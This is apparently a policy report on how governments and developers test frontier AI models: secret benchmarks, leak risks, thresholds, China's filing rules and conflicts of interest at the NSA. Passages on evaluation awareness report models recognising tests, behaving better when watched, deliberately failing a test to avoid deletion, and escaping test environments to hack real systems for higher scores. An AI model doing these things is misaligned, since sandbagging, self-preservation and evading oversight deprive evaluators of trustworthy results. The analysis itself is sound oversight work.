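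When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it measured about 10%. The gap between that score and OpenAI's December result is weak evidence of cheating. OpenAI had released a different version of the model from the one it tested in December, it had probably used more computing power per problem in its own test, and Epoch AI's set of problems had changed in the meantime. But because OpenAI had funded the test and held most of the answers, outsiders could not rule out cheating. A contract for a held-out test should require disclosure of the funder before anyone reports a score, ban training on the material, and keep part of the test from the funder.

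Developers sometimes write tests together. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic was creating a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. A shared measure helps companies compare results and agree on which jailbreaks matter, but it can't serve as a held-out test of those companies' models unless someone else writes and keeps the questions.

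### Three holders of secret tests

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, under a different division from CAISI. The road map, published on 24 July (NIST, 2026), describes two ways to take part. An organisation with an original dataset that nobody else can get may propose a task for it, and in return learns how leading models do on its own problem. NIST keeps the data in a "sequestered" environment that developers can't access. Model developers sign a participation agreement and connect their model through AITE's standard interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and scores them all with the same formula. It then publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

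NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests. One has 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. NIST scores it by the average squared distance between the model's answer and the right one. Another has 10,000 trials on human genetic variants, scored by error rate. The third has 3,000 trials on recognising public safety events in images. NIST scores it with a detection cost function, which normally adds up missed events and false alarms, weighted by how much each kind of mistake matters.

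All three are image analysis tasks, and none measures a dangerous capability, so a model could top every AITE table and still be very good at designing chemical weapons. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* nevertheless described the programme as "focused on AI model safety analysis". NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

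AITE is more useful as an example of procedure. Different people supply the data, supply the model and score the results, a separation that would also suit a dangerous-capability test. The programme is still small. It launched with results from a single model, and NIST will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models in the first phase. NIST promises to treat data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is sensitive but not classified. That protection would not be enough for questions that draw on classified weapons knowledge.

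DualChem, which Scale AI published on 28 October 2026, comes closer to the dangers governments worry about. Scale, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests, built it with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts selected its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and that reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help somebody make a useful material or a harmful one.

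Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem. Accuracy was generally around 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. The standard error of a score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For a score of 67% on 600 questions, this gives √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 4 points, so the best models' accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 63% and 71%.

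This matches intervals others have published for a similar test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives 95% intervals of 4.2 to 4.6 points either way for scores on 408 chemistry questions. Most of the extra width comes from the smaller number of questions.

A DualChem score of 67% means that a model answered 67% of the questions correctly. It doesn't measure how much the model would help a would-be poisoner, because much of the work of making a chemical weapon is done in the laboratory. The researchers' findings about safeguards may be more useful to a regulator. Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

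Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that held-out data was key because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But Scale works for private clients as well as governments, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025. This conflict of interest is not evidence that any questions have leaked. A more ordinary risk is that developers could have recorded the questions during the first round of testing, if Scale reached their closed models through their servers, as testers usually do. DualChem would then be less reliable for those developers' next models than it was for the first 30 models tested.

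The threshold for covered frontier models is tied to the NSA's cyber benchmark, which is classified. Axios reported in July that agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up the benchmarking process. Classification strongly deters staff from leaking questions, since anyone who discloses one risks prosecution. But the NSA can't send classified questions to a developer's ordinary servers, so it has to test the model in a classified setting. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for this.

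| | AITE | DualChem | NSA benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the questions | NIST, for outside data providers | Scale AI, with CAISSI as its partner | The NSA |
| Subject | Image analysis in science and public safety | Chemistry with useful and harmful applications | Cyber capabilities |
| What outsiders can see | Task descriptions, scoring formulas, results by model | Number and subjects of the questions, general results | Almost nothing |
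| Main weakness | Published scores invite repeated submissions | The company that writes the test also works for industry | Nobody outside can check it |

### What secrecy costs

Tests contain mistakes, and fewer people can find them when a test is secret. UK AISI's tests have included an impossible hacking task and a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in the Zero Energy network. Outsiders could allow for both mistakes because the institute publishes accounts of its work. If the tests had been classified, outsiders would probably not have learned of the mistakes, even if someone at the agency had noticed them.

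Errors in the answer key can matter more than sampling error. If 5% of the answers in DualChem's key were wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score only 95%. That 5-point error is larger than the 4 points of sampling error, and adding questions of the same quality would not reduce it.

A developer has little basis for contesting an unwelcome result from a secret test. If the NSA decides that a model counts as a covered frontier model, the company can't show that a task was badly designed, or that the testing software gave away a password, because it hasn't seen the task or the record of the run. Mistakes that make models look safer, such as a broken task that no model can solve, are more dangerous, and developers have no reason to complain about them.

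### Ways to check a secret test

Testers can publish questions once they stop using them, so that outside experts can check the answers and developers can see how earlier results came about. This works well for AITE's image tasks. Correct answers to weapons questions, however, are dangerous even after the test is retired, so the tester would have to withhold those questions or show them only to people with clearance.

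Old questions can also help detect leaks. For example, a tester can give a model 300 questions that have been in use for a year and 300 new ones of similar difficulty, then compare the scores. If the true scores are near 67%, the gap would have to reach about 7.5 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The check can therefore catch a large leak but will often miss a small one.

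Sharing only a few sample questions keeps more of the test secret. Before the real test, a developer can use them to check whether its model can use the testers' tools and answer in the required format, which was a problem when the two institutes tested o1 in 2024. The samples should come from outside the live set. They still show developers what kind of question to prepare for, so a test of dangerous skills should include a wider range of questions than its samples do.

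Test writers also have to replace questions as models improve. A study from the research organisation RAND, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer yield useful information. A group of hard tasks still separates strong models from weak ones, and models' recent gains came mainly on those tasks.

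The RAND researchers used item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. With a = 1, a model whose ability is four units above the question's difficulty answers correctly 98% of the time. A model one unit better does so 99% of the time, so the question is of little use for telling the two apart.

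The same method lets testers change their questions and still track progress. They keep some old questions alongside the new ones, and use the old ones to place the new ones on the same scale. China's standard for generative AI also calls for regularly refreshed question banks. But experts must spend time writing and checking each new question, and the old questions that link the two versions have had longer to leak.

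The most practical way to catch errors in classified tests is a second review by experts who have clearance but do not work for the agency that wrote the questions. They could come from a national laboratory or an allied government. Before the test, they would solve a sample of tasks to find wrong answers in the answer key and problems that cannot be solved. If a result was disputed, they would check the questions and the model's records, then tell the developer whether a mistake had changed the outcome, without revealing the task. A cleared employee of the developer would be more motivated to find mistakes, but would return to the company knowing the questions.

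Reviewers also need to know that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. A simple safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code. Before the test, the testers add random text to the file of questions and answers, so that nobody can guess its contents from the code, and give the developer the code. When they later show the file to reviewers or retire the questions, anyone with the file can recompute the code and check that it matches. The developer can hash its model's weights in the same way to show that it did not switch models. A hash offers no protection against questions that were bad from the start.

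### Hiding the questions and the weights from each other

Even with these safeguards, whoever hosts the model could misuse the other side's secrets. A shared secure facility would remove most of this risk.

Such a facility usually relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is sealed off even from the machine's owner. The two sides first agree on a program that loads the model, runs the test questions on it and produces the results. The chip then issues a signed statement, called an attestation, with a hash of the program it is running. Each side checks the attestation before sending the enclave the key to its encrypted material.

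If the program in the enclave releases only a score, the tester can't read the records to see whether the model cheated. If it releases every answer in full, a dishonest tester could slip in prompts designed to extract the developer's secrets, or use the answers to train another model. A reasonable compromise is to let a few named testers read the full records in a secure room and allow only scores and short findings to leave it. Agents are harder to test this way than question-and-answer models because they need tools and a simulated network, which must run inside the enclave or connect to it safely.

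The pilot by Anthropic and UK AISI covered only small systems. A frontier model spread over many chips is much harder to protect, since every chip and every connection between them must be secured. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves.

Cryptography without special hardware offers stronger guarantees in theory. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted, but it is still far too slow for large models. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a given answer without revealing the weights. This helps prevent a developer from swapping in a different model for the test, but it doesn't prevent the questions from leaking, because a developer that runs the test itself still sees them.

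For the next few years, governments will probably rely on a trusted custodian for most secret tests. NIST already plays this role in AITE and promises to protect both the datasets and the models. An enclave would be most worthwhile for a small set of sensitive questions that a government would otherwise not ask.

### When the model recognises the test

Even if the questions never leak, a model can still identify a task as a likely test. The task may be unusually tidy, involve a company that doesn't exist, or include a password left in an implausibly convenient place.

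In its pre-release tests, UK AISI looked for signs that models suspected they were being evaluated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng.

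The figure includes any run in which the model raised the possibility of a test, even if it then carried on as usual, so it doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested. The figure also needs a comparison with real use. If the model had the same suspicion in 90% of ordinary jobs, it could hardly tell tests from real use. UK AISI's investigation of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), notes that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use.

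Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 was lower, at 43%, but its condition was stricter. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviewed each transcript of an automated test. A judge then scored how strongly the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, and Anthropic counted the transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

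What a model says is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK AISI's testing of the older Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said it thought it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor correctly identified them 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions.

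Some early evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a sentence in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the tempting shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Also, the model was told about the test and didn't have to guess. But the task was the same both times, and a tester who ran only the version with the added sentence would have thought Fable 5.2 far more honest than it was.

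A model that recognizes it is being tested can also distort capability tests. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers but handed in a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Keeping the questions secret would not have helped, because the model failed on purpose.

Testers can measure part of the effect by running two versions of each task, one of which says that it is a test, and reporting the difference. They can also give the model fewer clues by building tasks from records of real work without tidying them. Neither method shows what a model would do if it were certain that nobody was watching. UK AISI therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

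## Setting the threshold a model must meet

A model may score well because it is safe or because it noticed the test. Either way, somebody has to decide what the score means for the release. A threshold settles this in advance by specifying which result changes how the model is treated. The American government keeps its threshold secret, China publishes its pass marks, and developers set their own thresholds and judge whether their models have reached them.

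### What happens at the threshold

The mildest consequence of reaching a threshold is a review by testers or officials, who may find nothing wrong with the model. The American category of covered frontier model works this way. Something other than a test score can also trigger a review. According to a blog at the University of Cologne, Chinese rules on humanlike chatbots require a security assessment when, for example, a service launches, makes a major change to its technology, or reaches 1,000,000 registered or 100,000 monthly users. User numbers indicate how many people a fault could affect, whatever the model's abilities.

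If a model fails a safeguards threshold, the developer can still release it with added protections, such as stronger filters, a restricted list of customers or better security for the weights. A release threshold is stricter, because a model that fails it stays off the market until the developer changes the model.

A regulator needs separate thresholds for reviewing a model, requiring extra safeguards and refusing release, because some mistakes do more harm than others. An unnecessary review delays a developer by some weeks, while an unnecessary ban keeps it from releasing the product at all. On a test with 100 hacking tasks, a regulator might review any model that solves 20, require extra safeguards at 40 and refuse release at 70. A model that solves 38 would then get a review, and the reviewers could still impose conditions if they found a problem that the score didn't reflect. If the regulator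 had only a threshold for bans, it would have to set it low and ban harmless models, or set it high and let some dangerous ones be released without review.

A high score is a warning sign on a hacking test but a good result on a test of harmful content. The American threshold concerns what a model can do and the Chinese pass marks concern how it answers, so a model could easily meet one country's standard and still worry the other's officials.

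### The classified American threshold

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop and maintain a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. It isn't clear whether this phrase refers to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The director probably does both, since the order gives nobody else final authority over either.

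The order itself classifies only the benchmarking process. In August The Next Web reported that the threshold is classified too, and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". The order uses that phrase for the assessments of models. A developer could therefore learn how its model did without learning how close it came to the threshold. The NSA could also move the threshold between two releases, and a company whose new model became covered would not know whether this was because of the model or the threshold.

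Lawyers at Ropes & Gray note that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will be covered. The criteria also do not go through the public notice and comment that usually accompany federal standards. Foreign developers have another reason not to participate, because their own governments may object if they give a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

Hiding the threshold is a separate choice from hiding the questions. A developer that knows the exact score could keep its model just below it, for instance by training the model to fail a few more tasks. But developers need some idea of the threshold to plan a launch or decide early on to invest in safeguards. The government could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and disclosure by publishing the threshold in words, such as "can break into a defended company network without human help", and keeping the tasks and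 the score secret.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

### Thresholds that developers set and judge

OpenAI, for example, sets its own thresholds in a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels, "high" and "critical", for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the high level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development. In the cyber category, critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. An internal safety group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

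UK AISI tested Astra in September. OpenAI classes the model's cyber capability as critical, a level that requires safeguards but doesn't ban a model outright. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is available to the public with its cyber safeguards on.

A threshold in words has the advantage that it describes the harm people are worried about, and staff can use any evidence that bears on it. Its weakness is that the company interprets the words and can rewrite them. The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Still, the Astra rating shows that a developer doesn't always grade itself leniently. (A critical rating may also help to sell the model to security firms.)

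### How China's filing system works

China's procedure applies to services for the public rather than to models themselves, so a company that uses a model only internally has nothing to file. Generative AI services with "public opinion or social mobilization attributes" must file or register through their local internet regulator, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The phrase refers to services that could spread opinions or help people organise, which probably includes most public chatbots.

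The provider first works out which procedure it needs. A company that developed or significantly modified its own model needs a full filing. If it only connects an application to a model that somebody else has already filed, it can simply register with the provincial authority, according to *CAC Filing System*, a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. Changing a filed model's weights or the main parts of its safety filters will probably require a full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. The algorithm also needs a separate filing with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination a "dual filing" requirement.

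The provider then tests the service itself or hires a third party. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the rules in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. The assessment report must give a result for every provision. If the provider did the testing in-house, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment must all sign the report.

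The provider submits the report with its filing. The provincial authority and the national CAC both review it, which Tech Jacks Solutions estimates takes three to six months in total. Under TC260-003, a provider that misses a requirement can still show that it has achieved the same safety by other means, or explain what it has done and how it plans to comply. Its overall result is then "partially met", and the regulator has to decide what to do.

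By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the full filing, 446 of them that year. By 30 June 2026 the total was 988, plus 598 registered applications, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. About 40 services a month completed the filing in the first half of 2026, far more than the American or British institutes could test, which probably helps explain why the regulator leaves testing to applicants.

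### The Chinese pass marks

The current figures are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. In the table, a "clean" answer contains none of the 31 listed risks.

| | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
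|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | At least 90% clean answers on 1,000 or more sampled questions, in three separate checks: by people, by keywords and by a classification model | At least 90% on 1,000 or more, in two checks: by people and by technical means |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused, out of 300 or more | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused, out of 300 or more | Same |
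| Question bank for harmful content | At least 2,000 questions, with monthly updates | Same size and updates, and it must cover every language and medium of the service |
| Training data | 96% clean in a manual sample of 4,000 items, 98% in a technical sample of a tenth of the data | Same, for each medium separately |
| Hidden backdoors | No requirement | Regular inspections |
| Deception, self-replication, malware, biological and chemical weapons | A general duty to pay attention, without a test | No such clause |

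The main pass marks did not change, then, and the one passage about frontier risks disappeared from the requirements.

It makes sense to use both refusal tests, because a model that refused every question would produce no harmful content, and only the 5% limit on unnecessary refusals stops it from passing. The questions a model has to answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

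Of the 31 risks, eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed these standards and concluded that they reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The pass marks in the table don't limit how good a model can be at hacking.

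Providers can also influence their own scores by choosing many of the test questions. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks about core values and discrimination and at least 20 for each of the other 14, a total of 1,130. In a bank of 2,000, the provider can choose the other 870. Suppose a model answers 17% of the required questions badly, and the provider fills the rest of the bank with questions that the model always answers well. The model would give about 192 bad answers in 2,000 and score 90.4%, compared with 83% on the required questions alone.

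The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a reasonable way to make a model safer, but it is the opposite of a held-out test, and the instructions for building the question banks do not tell providers to keep the training questions out of the final assessment.

CSET doubts that companies will follow the standards closely while they are rushing to release new models. The Chinese pass mark is public, but outsiders usually can't check whether a model met it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers from 2021 to September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of those 31, the results came out at or before launch. The companies may well have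 tested many more models, because reports for the filing procedure go to the regulator and not to the public.

### Frontier risks in China's 2026 plans

Chinese officials have since returned to the risks that the 2025 standard left out. In September 2025 TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* warned that extremists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The committee's priorities for 2026 included the safety of AI agents and a grading scheme for AI applications. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Bowen, who chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety, called in March for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

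TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or acquire system permissions without authorisation. It describes cases in which models noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or broke out of the test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. It also warns of agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

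The framework is guidance and does not change the pass marks in the national standard. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said it is not compulsory but regulators can use it to judge companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies may therefore feel some pressure to test for these risks, but they have no pass mark to meet for them.

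Two other projects could lead to actual tests. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models. The benchmark's stated targets are data leaks and hallucinations, which are closer to the old content tests than to weapons or loss of control. In November, officials were reportedly preparing standards that would run from development to deployment and address AI escaping human control. The evidence for this plan is thin because AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarizes other outlets' reports and gives no timetable. So far, the changes of 2026 have expanded the official list of risks much more than the tests.

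### Luck near the pass mark

Even with good questions, a pass mark is less reliable than it appears. Suppose a model needs at least 900 clean answers on 1,000 sampled questions, a pass mark of 90%. A model whose true rate of clean answers is 89% will give 890 on average. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. The model therefore passes if its result is at least about one standard deviation above its average, which happens about 17% of the time. A model with a true rate of 91% fails about 12% of the time.

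Repeated attempts make this much worse. If the weaker model fails 83% of the time, it has about a 40% chance (0.83⁵) of failing five independent attempts in a row, so about 60% of the time it passes at least once without improving. TC260-003 does not limit how often a provider may test before it writes its report. A provider acting in good faith could run the test, make a small change that has no effect, run it again and stop at the first pass.

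The right retest rule largely removes the problem. This table compares several rules for the same two models.

| Rule | True rate 89%: chance of passing | True rate 91%: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, at least 900 of 1,000 | 17% | 88% |
| Best of five attempts | 60% | Over 99% |
| Two passes in a row | 3% | 77% |
| Five attempts added together, at least 4,500 of 5,000 | 1% | Over 99% |
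| One attempt, at least 916 of 1,000 | Under 1% | 27% |

Combining the results of all attempts works best because each retest then adds evidence about the same model instead of giving it a new chance to pass. This takes five times as much testing as a single attempt, but so does letting a developer try five times and keep the best result. Requiring two passes in a row keeps the weaker model out but also fails nearly a quarter of models at 91%.

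The last rule in the table shifts the burden of proof to the developer. With a pass mark of 916, a model whose true rate is exactly 90% passes only about 5% of the time, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that the model meets the standard. A developer needs a model somewhat better than the minimum to be reasonably sure of passing. A model with a true rate of 93% would pass about 96% of the time. The rule seems right when a wrongly approved model could do serious damage, but excessive when the only risk is that a chatbot is sometimes rude.

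The fewer questions a test has, the more its result depends on luck. China's refusal test has 300 questions and a pass mark of 95%, so a model that refuses only 94% of what it should refuse passes more than a quarter of the time.

These figures assume that each sample comes from a very large supply of questions. If a provider draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 and the model always answers a given question the same way, the weaker model's chance of passing once falls from 17% to about 9%. But each retest reuses about half of the earlier questions, and a provider that has trained on them in between will get a higher score that is only weak evidence of the model's ability.

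A retest rule should therefore count every attempt on the same version. The count can restart after a real change to the model, but the new test needs fresh questions, and the developer should have to describe the change before seeing the new score. Otherwise developers could restart the count with a trivial edit.

### A fixed line or a reasoned judgement

A pass mark for harmful content is partly arbitrary, since nobody can derive 90% from first principles, but its meaning is plain. A 90% pass mark allows one answer in ten to be harmful. A regulator can judge whether that rate is acceptable for a given kind of harm. It clearly isn't for instructions on making a weapon, because a user can ask ten times.

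Capability test results, such as those from DualChem, do not show whether danger begins at a score of 50%, at 80% or not at all. Scores depend on how hard the questions are, and the test does not measure other things that determine the danger, such as whether users can get materials and how well the targets defend themselves.

The score also depends on the testers' settings. A rule restricting models with a time horizon of ten hours or more would have applied to the best models when UK AISI tested them with its higher token limit, but not with its lower one. A numerical threshold therefore has to specify the tools, number of attempts and computing budget as well as the score.

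Testers can tie a score to something outside the test by comparing the model with human experts or running a human uplift study. They can also compare it with models already in use, on the reasoning that a new model adds little danger if it is no more capable. This last comparison takes few resources, but it can miss a large increase in capability that builds up in small steps from one model to the next, unless someone tracks the total change.

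The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that everyone can see whether a model has crossed it. Developers can plan for it, regulators can treat competitors alike, and an official under pressure from a company or a minister has less room to give way. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. The biology benchmark tasks that RAND found uninformative, for example, would make a useless threshold because every new model would fall on the same side of it. Developers also have a reason to aim for the number itself, as with any published target.

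In a reasoned judgement, someone weighs several kinds of evidence and writes down a conclusion. The evidence might include capability tests, studies of novices, attacks on the safeguards, the model's behaviour and the list of intended customers. METR reached its conclusion about Mythos 5 this way. A judgement can take into account a failed test or a late change to the model, but it is slower and harder to predict, and the result may depend on who makes it. This is one reason why it matters who has the power to set and apply thresholds.

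Evaluators who use several kinds of evidence must also decide how to combine them. A Chinese draft standard for grading AI applications has five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", and five areas of risk. The overall grade follows the highest and strictest standard that applies, according to China Briefing, so an application that is harmless in four areas and a major risk in the fifth is graded a major risk. For dangerous capabilities this is better than an average, because low risk in other areas doesn't make a model less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. But it produces more false alarms, since each additional test is another chance for a harmless model to score too high by luck.

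A fixed line works best as a review threshold, where speed and equal treatment matter and a mistake causes a delay of a few weeks. The decision to require safeguards or refuse release needs judgement, with written reasons that the developer can answer. The people who make that decision should state before the tests which results would lead them to refuse, because almost any score can seem acceptable once the tests are done and a launch date is approaching.

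## When the body that tests also sets the standard

An agency's promise to refuse models that get certain results means little if only the agency can check whether it kept that promise. Suppose an agency writes a test of 100 hacking tasks, sets a threshold of 40, runs the test and announces the outcome. If a model solves 41 tasks, the agency can restrict it, or it can strike out two tasks as faulty, repeat the test with a smaller computing budget, or raise the threshold to 45. Any of these changes may be justified, since some tasks really are faulty. But the agency judges its own changes, and outsiders hear only that the model was below the threshold.

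Honest mistakes are probably more common than deliberately manipulated results. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks are broken, and any careful check finds 60% of the broken ones. If the authors check their work and a separate team with different blind spots checks it again, an average of 1.6 broken tasks remain (10 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the authors do both checks themselves, nearly four may remain, because they will tend to overlook the same things.

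### Four problems and their signs

"Conflict of interest" covers at least four problems here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Signs an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The people who made the test judge whether it was any good | The agency never publishes a correction; nobody else has repeated its results; no dated record of the threshold exists |
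| Political pressure | Officials outside the testing body influence what it finds or publishes | Reports stop without a stated reason; leaders leave abruptly; similar results have different consequences for different companies |
| Dependence on developers | Testers go easy on the companies that supply their models and may hire them | Access shrinks after criticism; developers approve the text of reports; testers soon join companies they tested |
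| Interest in the capability | The agency wants to use what it is testing | The agency keeps a model after the test; its testers and its users have the same boss; it treats useful models differently |

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Directors resign for ordinary reasons, and an agency may have made no mistakes to correct. Several signs together are harder to explain innocently. A secretive agency can have all four problems without showing any of these signs.

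### The NSA's double role

The NSA writes the classified cyber benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, but the NSA's director has the final say on which models are covered. The order's text in the Federal Register requires the director to consult CISA but not the Treasury. In a post that Breaking Defense quoted, Koopman wrote that a developer "can't see or contest" the benchmark.

CISA could act as a check on the NSA if it had the means, but without access to the strongest models, its staff could hardly tell whether a benchmark was too easy for those models. In late April, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA may have gained access since the order.

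The NSA also uses such models. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force (nominee's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos on the defences of American military networks. According to Defense One's summary, the agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A separate directive from June told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

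It is hard to predict which way this interest would push a decision. An agency has a reason to call many models covered if it wants them early, but few if it wants to stay on good terms with a supplier. It might also prefer that a tool for finding software flaws reach other people slowly, because it can no longer exploit a flaw once somebody repairs it. The order reduces that temptation by putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse that coordinates such repairs.

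The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. Anthropic is suing the department, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the department's action. The NSA director may therefore have to judge Anthropic's models during the lawsuit, and Anthropic would have some reason to distrust an unfavourable decision even if it was correct.

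A December 2026 dispute about encryption is the best public example of these mixed motives. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISSI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. That is a good reason for the request, but the request would also suit a codebreaking agency that wanted to keep such methods to itself. The NSA later publicly urged a faster move to stronger encryption, which fits the security motive better because it will make some of the agency's own codebreaking harder.

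VandeHei also writes that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several", which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or his sources, and he approves of the government's approach. Lotz (2026) reports in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* that the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". That statement could be true even if the NSA had delayed one product by three weeks. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

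There is also some evidence that the NSA does not always get what it wants. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, which they had been using.

The NSA therefore has a problem of self-review and an interest in the capability it tests. It is not known whether either has distorted a decision, because there is no public list of covered models and outsiders have nothing to compare.

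### CAISSI's reports, leaders and chain of command

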